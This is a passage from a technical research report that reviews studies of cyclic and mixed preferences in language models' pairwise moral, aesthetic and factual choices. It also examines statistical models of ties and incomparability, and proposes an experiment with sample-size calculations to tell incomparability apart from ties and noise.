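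When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, much as most people in an earlier study did. But averaging can make the models' moral rankings look more stable than they are. None of Gemini's 12 sets had fitted a mixture before averaging, and for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Wasson and colleagues report the same mismatch for GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 had exactly its average ranking in the fourth severity group, under both orders.

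Averaging sets of choices can remove a violation of the mixture condition, but it cannot create one. If two sets each come from a mixture, their average comes from a larger mixture that draws on both.

A single ranking can appear or disappear. In an example that Wasson and colleagues give, one set has

p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(A,C) = 0.9,

which fits the ranking A, B, C. Another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A mostly beats B, B mostly beats C, and C mostly beats A. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the model could not rank the options, although it had a ranking in both conditions.

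The averages combine different situations as well as different orders. A model could reasonably rate cruelty to an animal as worse than disloyalty in one pair of examples and less bad in another, so its ranking can change between severity groups without being inconsistent. The ranking is inconsistent if it changes only because of the order of the two situations.

### Violations that equal noise cannot explain

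Chawla and colleagues tested whether violations of the strong condition were larger than a single noisy scale would produce. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life (the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay). The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with people.

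The researchers ordered the 50 items in each task by average win rate. For every triple A, B, C in that order where p(A,C) was below the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), they measured the shortfall. If the wetland beats the paintings 80 percent of the time, the paintings beat the playgrounds 70 percent of the time, and the wetland beats the playgrounds 60 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

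Some shortfall would occur by chance even if all the items sat on a single scale. To estimate how much, they fitted a non-decreasing curve of any shape that predicts each choice probability from the difference between two items' average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and compared their average shortfall with the shortfall in the real data.

In nearly every case, the shortfall was significantly larger than the simulations predicted. To check that pooling wasn't the cause, the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The table gives the median amount, in percentage points, by which the shortfall exceeded the simulated one.

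| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | not reported |

These results were all statistically significant. They are good evidence that the models' choices do not come from one scale with the same noise for every option, and that averaging over wordings and orders does not fully explain the violations.

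But the test doesn't rule out every single-scale model. A Thurstone model with unequal variances, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can violate the strong condition, although Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy it. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that random utility models in the broad sense, which include mixtures of orderings, may violate even the weak condition.

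Not every violation is a cycle, either. The researchers report some clear cycles, such as GPT-OSS 20B tending to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favouring sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. But the average shortfall combines such cycles with triples in which A beats C less often than expected, much as the value-ladder scores combined cycles with small dips.

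### One scale or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from several rankings, and describe it as a "parliament of thoughts". They test this with a mixture Bradley–Terry model. It has up to five components, each with its own value for every item. For each answer, the model draws component k with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's values:

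p(A,B) = Σ_k π_k · [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(a_k − b_k))) ].

The coin toss allows for answers in which the language model picks at random.

The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of components. Two components with equal weight count as 2, while two with weights of 90 and 10 percent count as about 1.4, because the smaller one contributes less to the count.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
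|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in them. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This test guards against the objection that a model with more parameters will always better fit the data it was fitted to.

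Some components have a plausible interpretation. In the human Moral Machine data, the largest component (59 percent of the weight) gives priority to children and pregnant women, and another (26 percent) gives priority to law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single component that resembled the first of these. The two components of Gemma 3 12B had no clear interpretation. One of them gave a child in a stroller lower priority than a pregnant woman, although a ranking that prioritizes the vulnerable should give high priority to both.

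The comparison with humans is also limited because the human data combine choices by many people, so the components there may simply reflect disagreement among them. Components in a language model's choices have no such obvious source, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for them. They suggest looking for evidence in the models' reasoning or internal activity.

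The two tables aren't entirely consistent. In eight cases, including three of the four tasks for each Gemma model, the effective number of components is 1.00 but the violations of the strong condition are significant. A single component with coin tosses always satisfies the strong condition, so something other than the fitted mixture must cause these violations, such as a quirk in how the model compares two particular items.

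The high counts also warrant caution. In simulations with known answers, the method worked well for up to four components but less well for five, and the largest estimates, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the maximum of five. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains in prediction on jokes and city populations to choices that were nearly consistent with one component, but their counts for those tasks are as high as 3.49 and 4.86. They also note that correlated noise, in which the values of some items rise and fall together, can look like several components.

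### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

Song and colleagues found that a mixture best described most Llama models, and Chawla and colleagues found that it often predicted choices better than a single scale. Wasson and colleagues found that only 22 percent of their sets fitted a mixture, and they conclude that there is little evidence that models draw on several rankings of moral principles.

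Pooling probably explains part of this conflict. Song and colleagues pooled both presentation orders before testing for a mixture. Chawla and colleagues kept the conditions separate when they tested the strong condition, but their main analysis pooled four wordings and two orders. If a language model follows one ranking when the prompt tells it to act as a professional comedian and another when it doesn't, the pooled choices could yield two components even though the model never switches rankings within either prompt. This effect can be large. In Wasson and colleagues' data, averaging raised the fit from 13 of 60 sets to four of five models. Fitting the mixture separately to each combination of wording and order would show how many components remain.

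The studies also address different questions. Chawla and colleagues ask whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether any mixture reproduces the probabilities almost exactly. Every set of probabilities that the mixture Bradley–Terry model can produce satisfies the mixture condition, so the model cannot perfectly fit a set that fails the second test. But it could still predict that set better than a single scale does.

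The exact test is also very strict when a model is decisive. Suppose p(A,B) = 0.99, p(B,C) = 0.99 and p(A,C) = 0.97. The model follows the ranking A, B, C almost every time, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which is just above the limit of 1. Something like this seems to have happened with at least two of GPT-5.2's sets and one of Llama 4's, which followed one ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair and still failed the mixture test. The 22 percent figure therefore understates how many sets are close to a mixture. Reporting how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

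The researchers also collected the choices differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers and let reasoning models finish their reasoning. A model could bring up children's welfare in one reasoning text and obedience to the law in another, then choose accordingly, which would resemble drawing a ranking. Wasson and colleagues used first-token probabilities, which come before any such text. But reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B is not a reasoning model and had up to 4.48 components. The studies also differ in their models and subjects, and neither group tested the same model with both methods.

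The evidence therefore suggests that some models draw from a mixture of rankings on some tasks, particularly the Moral Machine, but it doesn't establish that models generally do. It also leaves open whether such a mixture would amount to incomparability.

### Cycles about facts

The most useful comparison for incomparability is between the value tasks and the factual tasks. Each city has a population and each isotope a half-life, so both factual tasks have a correct order. Chawla and colleagues also ensured that any two cities differed by at least 3,000 people. No competing values could make Denver and Louisville incomparable in population. Yet nearly all the models measurably violated the strong condition on both factual tasks, and several had more than one component.

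With wording and order fixed, violations were larger for half-lives than for jokes in five of the six models with both figures. They were larger on the Moral Machine than for half-lives in five of the same six. If violations measured how far a model's values conflict, we would have little reason to expect more of them from questions about isotopes than from questions about humour. The difficulty of the comparison seems to matter at least as much as conflict between values, since questions about familiar cities produced fewer violations than questions about obscure isotopes in all six models.

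A model's confusion can resemble a mixture of rankings, as it did with Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st in its largest component. In the main analysis, 13.8 percent of triples that included Denver violated the strong condition, compared with an average of 5.7 percent for the task. (An appendix gives an overall rate of 42 percent for the same model, probably because it uses a different cut-off.) Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem with Louisville. DeepSeek-R1 may recall different information about Denver in different comparisons, so these results don't show that it values the city's population in several ways.

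Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as plural values in the moral and aesthetic tasks and as "structured confusion" in the factual ones. This is plausible, but the statistical model does not distinguish values from confusion. It finds several components in both groups of tasks, so the interpretation depends on what the researchers know about the tasks. Moral questions can also confuse an AI model. The Moral Machine question asked whom the car should sacrifice, so a model that sometimes answered as if asked whom to save would produce two opposite rankings without any conflict between values.

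A factual task can still serve as a control if it is as hard for the model as the value task. For the wetland, the paintings and the playgrounds, a researcher could take three similar past projects that the model knows only partly and ask, in pairs, which cost more. If cycles are about as common in those answers as in the model's choices between the original projects, they give no reason to think the model cannot rank those projects. If the value task produced more cycles, that would be more interesting, but the model might still be mixing several rankings or comparing each pair on a different basis.

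## Which statistical models leave room for incomparability?

Single-scale models and mixtures of orderings both assume that the chooser has a complete ranking each time it answers, so neither can represent the answer "these cannot be compared". Statisticians began adding ties to models of paired comparisons in the 1960s, and economists later used several scales of value to represent incomplete preferences. Drago and colleagues combine these approaches in a model with separate outcomes for ties and incomparability.

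### Ties on a single line

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference she observes falls below a threshold, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains. Let Δ = a − b be the gap in value between the wetland A and the paintings B, let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and let θ, which is at least 1, set the threshold. Then

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − ln θ) and P(A wins or ties) = σ(Δ + ln θ).

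Davidson (1970) started from an axiom of Luce's, which requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths. His model gives each outcome a weight and divides it by the sum of all three:

A wins: exp(Δ/2), B wins: exp(−Δ/2), tie: ν.

If researchers discard the ties, Davidson's model reduces to exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model does not.

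The table sets θ = 3 and ν = 2, so that equal options tie half the time in both models.

| Gap Δ | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both models to contests between chatbots, where ties are frequent. The models suit that purpose, but they cannot represent a chooser that has no ranking between wetlands and paintings. Suppose the chooser clearly prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. If A is at least as high on the line as B, then A+ is at least as far above B as it is above A, so A+ must beat B at least as decisively as it beats A. If B is higher than A, then B+ must beat A by the same reasoning. The models therefore require at least one of the two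 improvements to settle the choice, whereas a chooser with no ranking across kinds could leave the choice unsettled after either improvement.

Researchers could try to repair Davidson's model by using a larger ν for pairs whose options differ in kind. With ν = 1,000, a gap of 4 would still produce a tie 99 percent of the time. But both A and A+ would then tie with B, although B cannot be exactly as good as both. A large enough improvement to A would also end the tie, whatever the value of ν. With ν = 1,000 and a gap of 20, A would win 96 percent of the time.

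According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the fitted values in Davidson's model make each option's expected points match its observed points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. So if researchers record "cannot be compared" as a tie, each such answer affects the scale much as it does under the half-vote rule. The model also predicts how often ties occur, but it uses a single ν for all pairs, so it cannot show that ties are concentrated in comparisons between wetlands and paintings.

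### Several utilities at once

Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, represents an incomplete preference by giving each option several numbers instead of one. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) states the general idea with a set U of utility functions, each of which gives every option a number:

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

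Under this definition, the chooser prefers A to B if no utility ranks A lower and at least one ranks it higher, and prefers B if the reverse holds. The chooser is indifferent if every utility gives A and B the same number. The options are incomparable if one utility ranks A higher and another ranks B higher.

Suppose the fund has two utilities for a project that restores h hectares and p paintings:

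u₁ = 2h + p and u₂ = h + 2p.

On u₁, a hectare is worth two paintings, and on u₂ it is worth half a painting. Ten paintings score 10 on u₁ and 20 on u₂, while the 10-hectare wetland scores 20 and 10, so the fund cannot rank them. An eleventh hectare raises the wetland's scores to 22 and 11, which is better than the smaller wetland on both utilities but still worse than the paintings on u₂. The fund prefers the wetland if the wetland has at least 20 hectares and the paintings if it has 5 or fewer.

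These two utilities therefore reproduce the range of unranked wetlands used in earlier examples. A single scale with a fixed threshold cannot do this if the chooser notices one extra hectare. The utilities also determine whether a large improvement to one option makes it preferable. If u₁ measured only hectares and u₂ only paintings, no wetland, however large, would be preferable to the paintings.

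*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extends this approach to lotteries. If preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them, and one lottery is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The theorem places a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list meets. The set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense, so a complete record of the preferences would determine it.

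Lotteries can measure the conflict between the utilities. Suppose a 40-hectare project might fail and restore nothing. With the utilities above, the fund prefers the project to ten paintings if the chance of success is at least 50 percent, prefers the paintings if the chance is 12.5 percent or less, and has no ranking in between. These limits recover the exchange rates of half a painting and two paintings per hectare.

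The set of utilities need not describe a conflict between values. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* notes that such representations can also express incomplete beliefs, so a chooser might instead have several views about the chance of success. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions cases where the decision maker consists of several agents with their own utilities, such as a board of trustees.

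A multi-utility preference cannot form a cycle. If every utility ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, every utility also ranks A at least as high as C. Forced choices could still form a cycle because of how a chooser settles unranked pairs.

### A Bradley–Terry model with four answers

A set of utilities determines which relation holds between two options, but not how often an imperfect chooser reports it. Drago and colleagues model those probabilities with a multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. They treat ties and incomparability as separate answers and cite two studies in support. Tversky and Shafir (1992) found that people defer more often when options conflict, and Dhar (1997) found that they also defer more often when options are similarly attractive.

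As before, let d₁ be A's advantage for nature and d₂ its advantage for art. With two objectives, the scores are:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A preferred | (d₁ + d₂) / 2 |
| B preferred | −(d₁ + d₂) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ·\|d₁ − d₂\| / √2 |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The parameter α controls how readily the person reports a tie, β controls her general tendency to call options incomparable, and γ controls how strongly she responds to a difference between the two advantages. With one objective and no incomparability, the model reduces to Davidson's.

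Setting α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1 gives these probabilities:

| (d₁, d₂) | A preferred | B preferred | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| (2, −2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| (4, 0.5) | 0.41 | less than 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

The results in the first three rows are sensible. In the fourth, A is better for both nature and art, yet the most likely answer is that the options are incomparable. This happens because the incomparability score depends on how much the advantages differ, even when both favour the same option. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, a γ below about 0.71 prevents this problem. With γ = 0.5, the probability of preferring A in the fourth row rises to 0.65, while the probability of incomparability in the second row falls to 0.53. They can guarantee that the model avoids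 the problem and meets their other requirements only when there are two or three objectives.

A lower γ also relaxes the rule that all utilities must agree. Starting from (2, −2) with γ = 0.5, preference becomes more likely than incomparability once A's utility for nature rises by about 9.7, even though A remains worse for art. This seems reasonable when weighing a river delta against one damaged painting, but it means the model no longer treats every conflict between objectives as incomparability.

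### Why the model is hard to fit

Researchers fit such a model by minimising a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answers. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference in value, which means it has no separate valleys where a search for the minimum could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of four answers with two or more objectives can have a loss that is convex in the differences for every answer and also meet three requirements:

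- A preference is the likeliest answer when one option has large, equal advantages on every objective.
- "Equal" is the likeliest answer when all differences approach zero.
- "Incomparable" is the likeliest answer when the advantages are large and equal in size but favour different options.

The proof uses differences of the form (x, −x), with x ranging from very large negative to very large positive values. At both ends, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability stays above one quarter and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so the probability of "incomparable" is the same at every x. Since "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable" at x = 0, this constant probability is below one half.

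By convexity, the probability of "equal" then approaches zero at both ends. The two preference probabilities approach positive values there, so they must also be constant. The probability of "equal" is the remainder, so it is constant too, and therefore zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that it be highest at x = 0.

In practice, a search may stop at a fit that is better than nearby fits but not the best one. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error with two terms, one that shrinks as the data grow and one that does not, which is proportional to the share of incomparable answers. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best fit, if one exists, by solving a finite number of convex problems. An efficient procedure for three objectives remains an open problem.

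Even a perfect fit would not identify the objectives. The data cannot separate γ from the size of the conflict, because a larger conflict with a proportionally smaller γ gives the same probabilities. For example, differences of (3, 1) with γ = 0.5 and (6, −2) with γ = 0.125 predict identical answers, although A is better on both objectives in the first case and worse for art in the second. The answers do determine the sum of the utilities. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities can produce the same answers, even with γ fixed.

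### Applying it to a language model

The model can represent a small-improvement result when the chooser is allowed to decline. Suppose α = 0.5, β = −3 and γ = 0.5, and A differs from B by (40, −40). If A+ is better than A by 10 for nature, the chooser prefers A+ to A 98 percent of the time but almost always calls both A and A+ incomparable with B. Improving the paintings by 10 for art instead gives the corresponding result.

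The odds of preferring A to B are exp(d₁ + d₂), so the answers that name a winner follow an ordinary Bradley–Terry scale. In the example, A and B are level on this scale, but the odds of preferring A+ to B are about 22,000 to 1. If researchers predicted forced choices by removing the neutral answers and rescaling the rest, they would expect A+ to beat B almost every time. But a chooser that settles unranked pairs at random would pick A+ only half the time. The model therefore needs data in which the chooser could answer "incomparable". Fitting it to existing forced choices would not reveal which pairs the chooser would have called incomparable.

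Drago and colleagues designed the model for human feedback on a program's behaviour and illustrated it only in a small grid world. They assume researchers know the number of objectives and the features the utilities depend on. Neither is known in advance when a language model chooses between written outcomes. They also distinguish incomparability from abstention due to uncertainty, but a language model might use the same label for both.

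The model would need an additional term to capture position bias, because it assumes that reversing the options only reverses the preference. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that Davidson and Beaver (1977) modelled ties and order effects together, so a similar extension seems feasible.

### Is a mixture of orderings a rival explanation?

The same set of rankings can describe an incomplete preference or a mixture. A multi-utility chooser prefers one option to another only if all the rankings agree, while a mixture draws one ranking and follows it. A mixture that draws A+ > A > B half the time and B > A+ > A the other half produces the small-improvement pattern, in which it always chooses A+ over A but chooses each of them over B only half the time. A multi-utility chooser with the same rankings prefers A+ to A and cannot rank either against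 B. If it picks with equal probability when forced to choose between options it cannot rank, it produces exactly the same choice probabilities as the mixture.

Offering all three options at once doesn't distinguish incomparability from the mixture of complete rankings, which picks A+ half the time, B half the time and never A. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use this same pattern as an example of choices that a complete ranking with random tie-breaking cannot explain, and consider it much more reasonable to presume that the person is indecisive. Their example does not rule out a mixture of complete rankings.

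They also prove when a mixture of rankings can pass for an incomplete preference with random picking among unbeaten options. The condition is that, for any option on any menu, if every ranking in the mixture places something on the menu above that option, there must be one alternative on the menu that all the rankings place above it.

A compromise project can violate this condition. Suppose M restores five hectares and five paintings, and the mixture consists of the rankings A > M > B and B > M > A. When M is paired with either A or B, the mixture sometimes picks M. But when all three are available, it never picks M, because neither ranking puts M first. A chooser that cannot rank the three, and picks at random among options that nothing beats, would sometimes pick M. Forced choices can therefore distinguish some mixtures from incomparability, though they cannot do so for A, A+ and B.

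The condition holds for the three rankings that produce a cycle with probabilities of two thirds. Each option comes first in one ranking, and no option ranks above another in all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid's method would classify every pair as lacking a strict preference, even though each pair has a clear majority winner.

This shows how easy their criterion is to meet. It depends only on whether a choice sometimes happens, not how often, so an option picked 99 percent of the time doesn't count as strictly preferred. The authors say that mistakes or changing moods would more plausibly explain such a case, and they treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. Thurstone's model also meets it. For a noisy language model, researchers would have to decide how close to 100 percent counts as always, and the conclusion could depend on that decision.

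For some choice processes, a mixture and an incomplete preference are equally accurate descriptions. In Tversky's elimination by aspects, a chooser draws an attribute at random, with more important attributes more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. It repeats this until one option remains or the remaining options have the same attributes. Suppose A offers habitat, B offers art, and A+ offers habitat and a footpath. Habitat and art have weight 1, and the footpath has weight 0.1. Then

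p(A+,A) = 1, p(A,B) = 0.5 and p(A+,B) = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52.

This is nearly the small-improvement pattern. Tversky showed that a mixture of orderings can reproduce any such process, and Ok and Tserenjigmid show that an incomplete preference can too. That preference ranks one option above another only if it has all the other's attributes and at least one more. If a language model chose this way, it would be misleading to ask which of the two descriptions was the real one.

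The mixture and multi-utility models predict different answers if each answer follows a ranking that the language model could report. A language model that has drawn the ranking A+, A, B prefers A to B at that moment, so it should report that preference even when it is allowed to answer "cannot be compared". A multi-utility chooser should answer "cannot be compared". This test depends on the language model using that answer to report incomparability, and a trained habit of caution could make a mixture look like incomparability.

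Another test would be to ask a language model to choose between A and B, then between A+ and B in the same conversation. If the model draws one ranking for the whole conversation, and every ranking puts A+ above A, it can never pick A over B and then B over A+. If it has no ranking and makes each choice independently with equal odds, it will make that pair of choices in a quarter of conversations.

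That combination would be evidence against a ranking that lasts for the conversation, but not against a mixture that draws a new ranking for each question. *Stochastic choice and preferences*, by Agranov and Ortoleva, reports that people asked to choose repeatedly from the same options often change their answers, so there is no reason to assume that a ranking would last. The opposite result is also ambiguous, because a language model may choose the larger wetland only to agree with its previous answer. Researchers could check for this by writing a first answer into the conversation, choosing A or B at random, and seeing whether the model's next choice follows it.

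## Which combination of results would separate incomparability from a tie and from noise?

An even split, an abstention or a cycle can each have several causes, but each cause should produce a different pattern of results across several tests on the same pair. The predictions in the table are this report's own synthesis, and no published study has tested them together.

| Explanation | When the model may abstain | A+ against B, and B+ against A | Cycles | Swapping the order | Within one conversation |
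|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Equal" | The improved option wins both times | Only by chance | No effect | May switch between A and B, but picks A+ over B |
| Incomparability, random picking | "Cannot compare" | Both stay near 0.50 | Weak ones, by chance | No effect | May pick A over B, then B over A+ |
| Incomparability, fixed tie-breaking rule | "Cannot compare" | The rule still decides | Possible if the rule varies between pairs | No effect, unless the rule concerns position | Repeats its choice |
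| Noise around one ranking | Names a winner, or "equal" if the options are close | The improved option wins more often both times | Only by chance | No effect | Occasional reversals |
| Mixture of orderings | Names a winner, which varies | Both can stay near 0.50 | Possible, with limited strength | No effect | Consistent if one ordering lasts |
| Position bias | Depends on where each answer stands | Pooled figures stay near 0.50 | Possible if each pair appears in only one order | Reverses the choice | Favours the same position |
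| Topic refusal | Declines, even if one option is far better | Still declines | Too few answers to tell | No effect | Keeps declining |

If a chooser is indifferent between A and B, any real improvement to one should make it choose that one. A chooser that cannot rank the two and picks at random should still answer "cannot compare" after a small improvement to either.

A fixed rule for settling conflicts between priorities is harder to detect. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* simulates people who settle these conflicts in lexicographic, biased or random ways. A model with a lexicographic rule that puts nature first would choose the wetland every time, which would look like a firm preference.

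Noise around one ranking makes answers vary, but the better option is still chosen more often, and increasingly so as it improves. Ok and Tserenjigmid analyse noise in which a person with a complete ranking sometimes chooses an inferior option, but never more often than a better one. For such a person, an even split implies a tie. So if she picks wetland A+ more often than wetland A, both when only those two are on offer and when B is also available, she cannot split evenly between A and B and also between A+ and B.

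A model that switches between preference orderings picks a winner each time it answers, but the winner changes. Researchers can detect position bias by reporting results separately for each order of the options. To detect a topic refusal, they can offer a pair on the same topic with an obvious winner.

Some explanations remain alike even after all these tests:

- Incomparability with random picking and a mixture that draws a new ordering for every question can produce identical forced choices among A, A+, B and B+. Only the answer "cannot compare" separates them, and only if the model uses it as intended.
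- A rule of naming the first option whenever two options cannot be ranked looks the same as a position bias that affects only difficult pairs.
- A rule of always naming the wetland looks the same under forced choice as one ranking with very little noise.
- Indifference looks the same as noise around one ranking if the two options have almost the same value.

### The experiment in order

For the wetland and the paintings, a researcher could proceed as follows, starting a new conversation for each question:

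1. Find pairs that split evenly. The model chooses between many wetlands and sets of paintings at temperature 1.0, and the researcher keeps pairs with a choice probability near 0.50 in each presentation order. The researcher then collects new answers for those pairs and discards the old ones.
2. Check the improvements. The model should nearly always pick A+ over A and B+ over B.
3. Test each improved option against the other kind, A+ against B and B+ against A.
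4. Increase the improvement on each side until the choice flips, and report how far it had to go.
5. Repeat the comparisons with "equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers.

The new answers in step 1 matter because an uneven pair can look even in a small sample. If the model's true probability of choosing the wetland is 0.65, about 39 percent of samples of 20 answers will still split 10–10, 11–9 or 12–8 in either direction. The researcher would then run the later tests without knowing that the model prefers one option.

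If both improved options win in step 3, the pair was tied or nearly tied. If both comparisons stay near 0.50, a tie is very unlikely, but a mixture or a single scale with shared variation could still explain the result. If only one improvement settles the choice, the paintings may have a large variance, or the model may have no ranking over a range of wetlands, with A at the edge of that range. Step 4 helps to tell these two explanations apart.

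### How many answers are enough?

To distinguish a true choice probability p from 0.50 with 80 percent power, in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, a researcher needs about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

independent answers. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

| True probability | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.65 | 85 |
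| 0.60 | 194 |
| 0.55 | about 780 |

A tie usually predicts a large change in step 3, so a few dozen answers are enough to detect it. Incomparability predicts no change, and a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no change. With 29 answers, a test would miss a true probability of 0.60 about four times in five.

To claim that the extra hectare made no difference, a researcher should instead show that the probability lies within a narrow band around 0.50. If the true value is exactly 0.50, placing it between 0.40 and 0.60 with 80 percent power takes about 214 answers, using a one-sided 5 percent test at each limit. A band from 0.45 to 0.55 takes about 860. Step 2 needs fewer answers. If the model picks A+ over A in all 59 of 59 answers, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the true probability of picking A+ is at least 0.95.

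These numbers assume that each answer adds new information. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, so asking an identical question again tells the researcher almost nothing. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then m of them are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. When ρ is 1, this equals 1, however large m is.

Ajayi and colleagues made about 420,000 calls for each model at temperature 0, but used only 42,000 distinct prompts. Their test for an upward trend uses all 20 answers for each step, so it probably finds significant trends too easily, at least when a model answers without reasoning.

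Answers sampled from one prompt at temperature 1.0 are independent draws, but any quirk in the prompt's wording affects them all. Suppose a researcher uses eight wordings in both orders and collects 25 answers for each of the 16 versions. If answers to the same version have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 answers carry about as much information as 118 independent ones. Adding new wordings is therefore better than repeating the same ones, especially when the researcher can read the answer probabilities directly.

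### The width of the unresponsive range

Step 4 produces the most useful result in the experiment, the range over which the model has no ranking. Suppose the model has no ranking between ten paintings and any wetland from 5 to 20 hectares. The researcher can report this range as exchange rates, from half a painting to two paintings per hectare. Holding the wetland at 10 hectares and varying the number of paintings should give about the same rates. If it doesn't, the model may be responding to something else, such as round numbers.

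A tie has a range of almost zero width. Reporting the width is more informative than a verdict of "comparable" or "incomparable", because a range from 9.9 to 10.1 hectares would hardly matter to the fund. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, likewise propose measures for comparing how incomplete different choosers' preferences are.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) combined a series of small improvements with a neutral answer. Participants made 21 choices between an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. The chance of winning €15 from the known urn fell from 100 percent to zero in steps of 5 percentage points. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

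A tie could explain at most one neutral answer, but 48 percent of participants gave at least two, and more than 35 percent gave at least three. Among those who gave more than one, 83 percent gave them at consecutive steps, as one would expect if they had no ranking over a range.

The same reasoning can help when a language model uses neutral labels loosely. If it calls ten paintings "equal" to each of three wetlands, of 10, 11 and 12 hectares, but always prefers the larger of any two wetlands, at most one of the three "equal" answers can be an exact tie. Models also differ in how often they give neutral answers. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often answered "uncertain" about a tied item in a person's ranking, while Gemini never did. A model that never gives neutral answers will need the forced-choice version of the test.

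Cettolin and Riedl ran two further experiments to check their interpretation. In one, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, and 90 percent of participants gave the neutral answer at most once. This counts against carelessness, or a general failure to notice small differences, as the main explanation.

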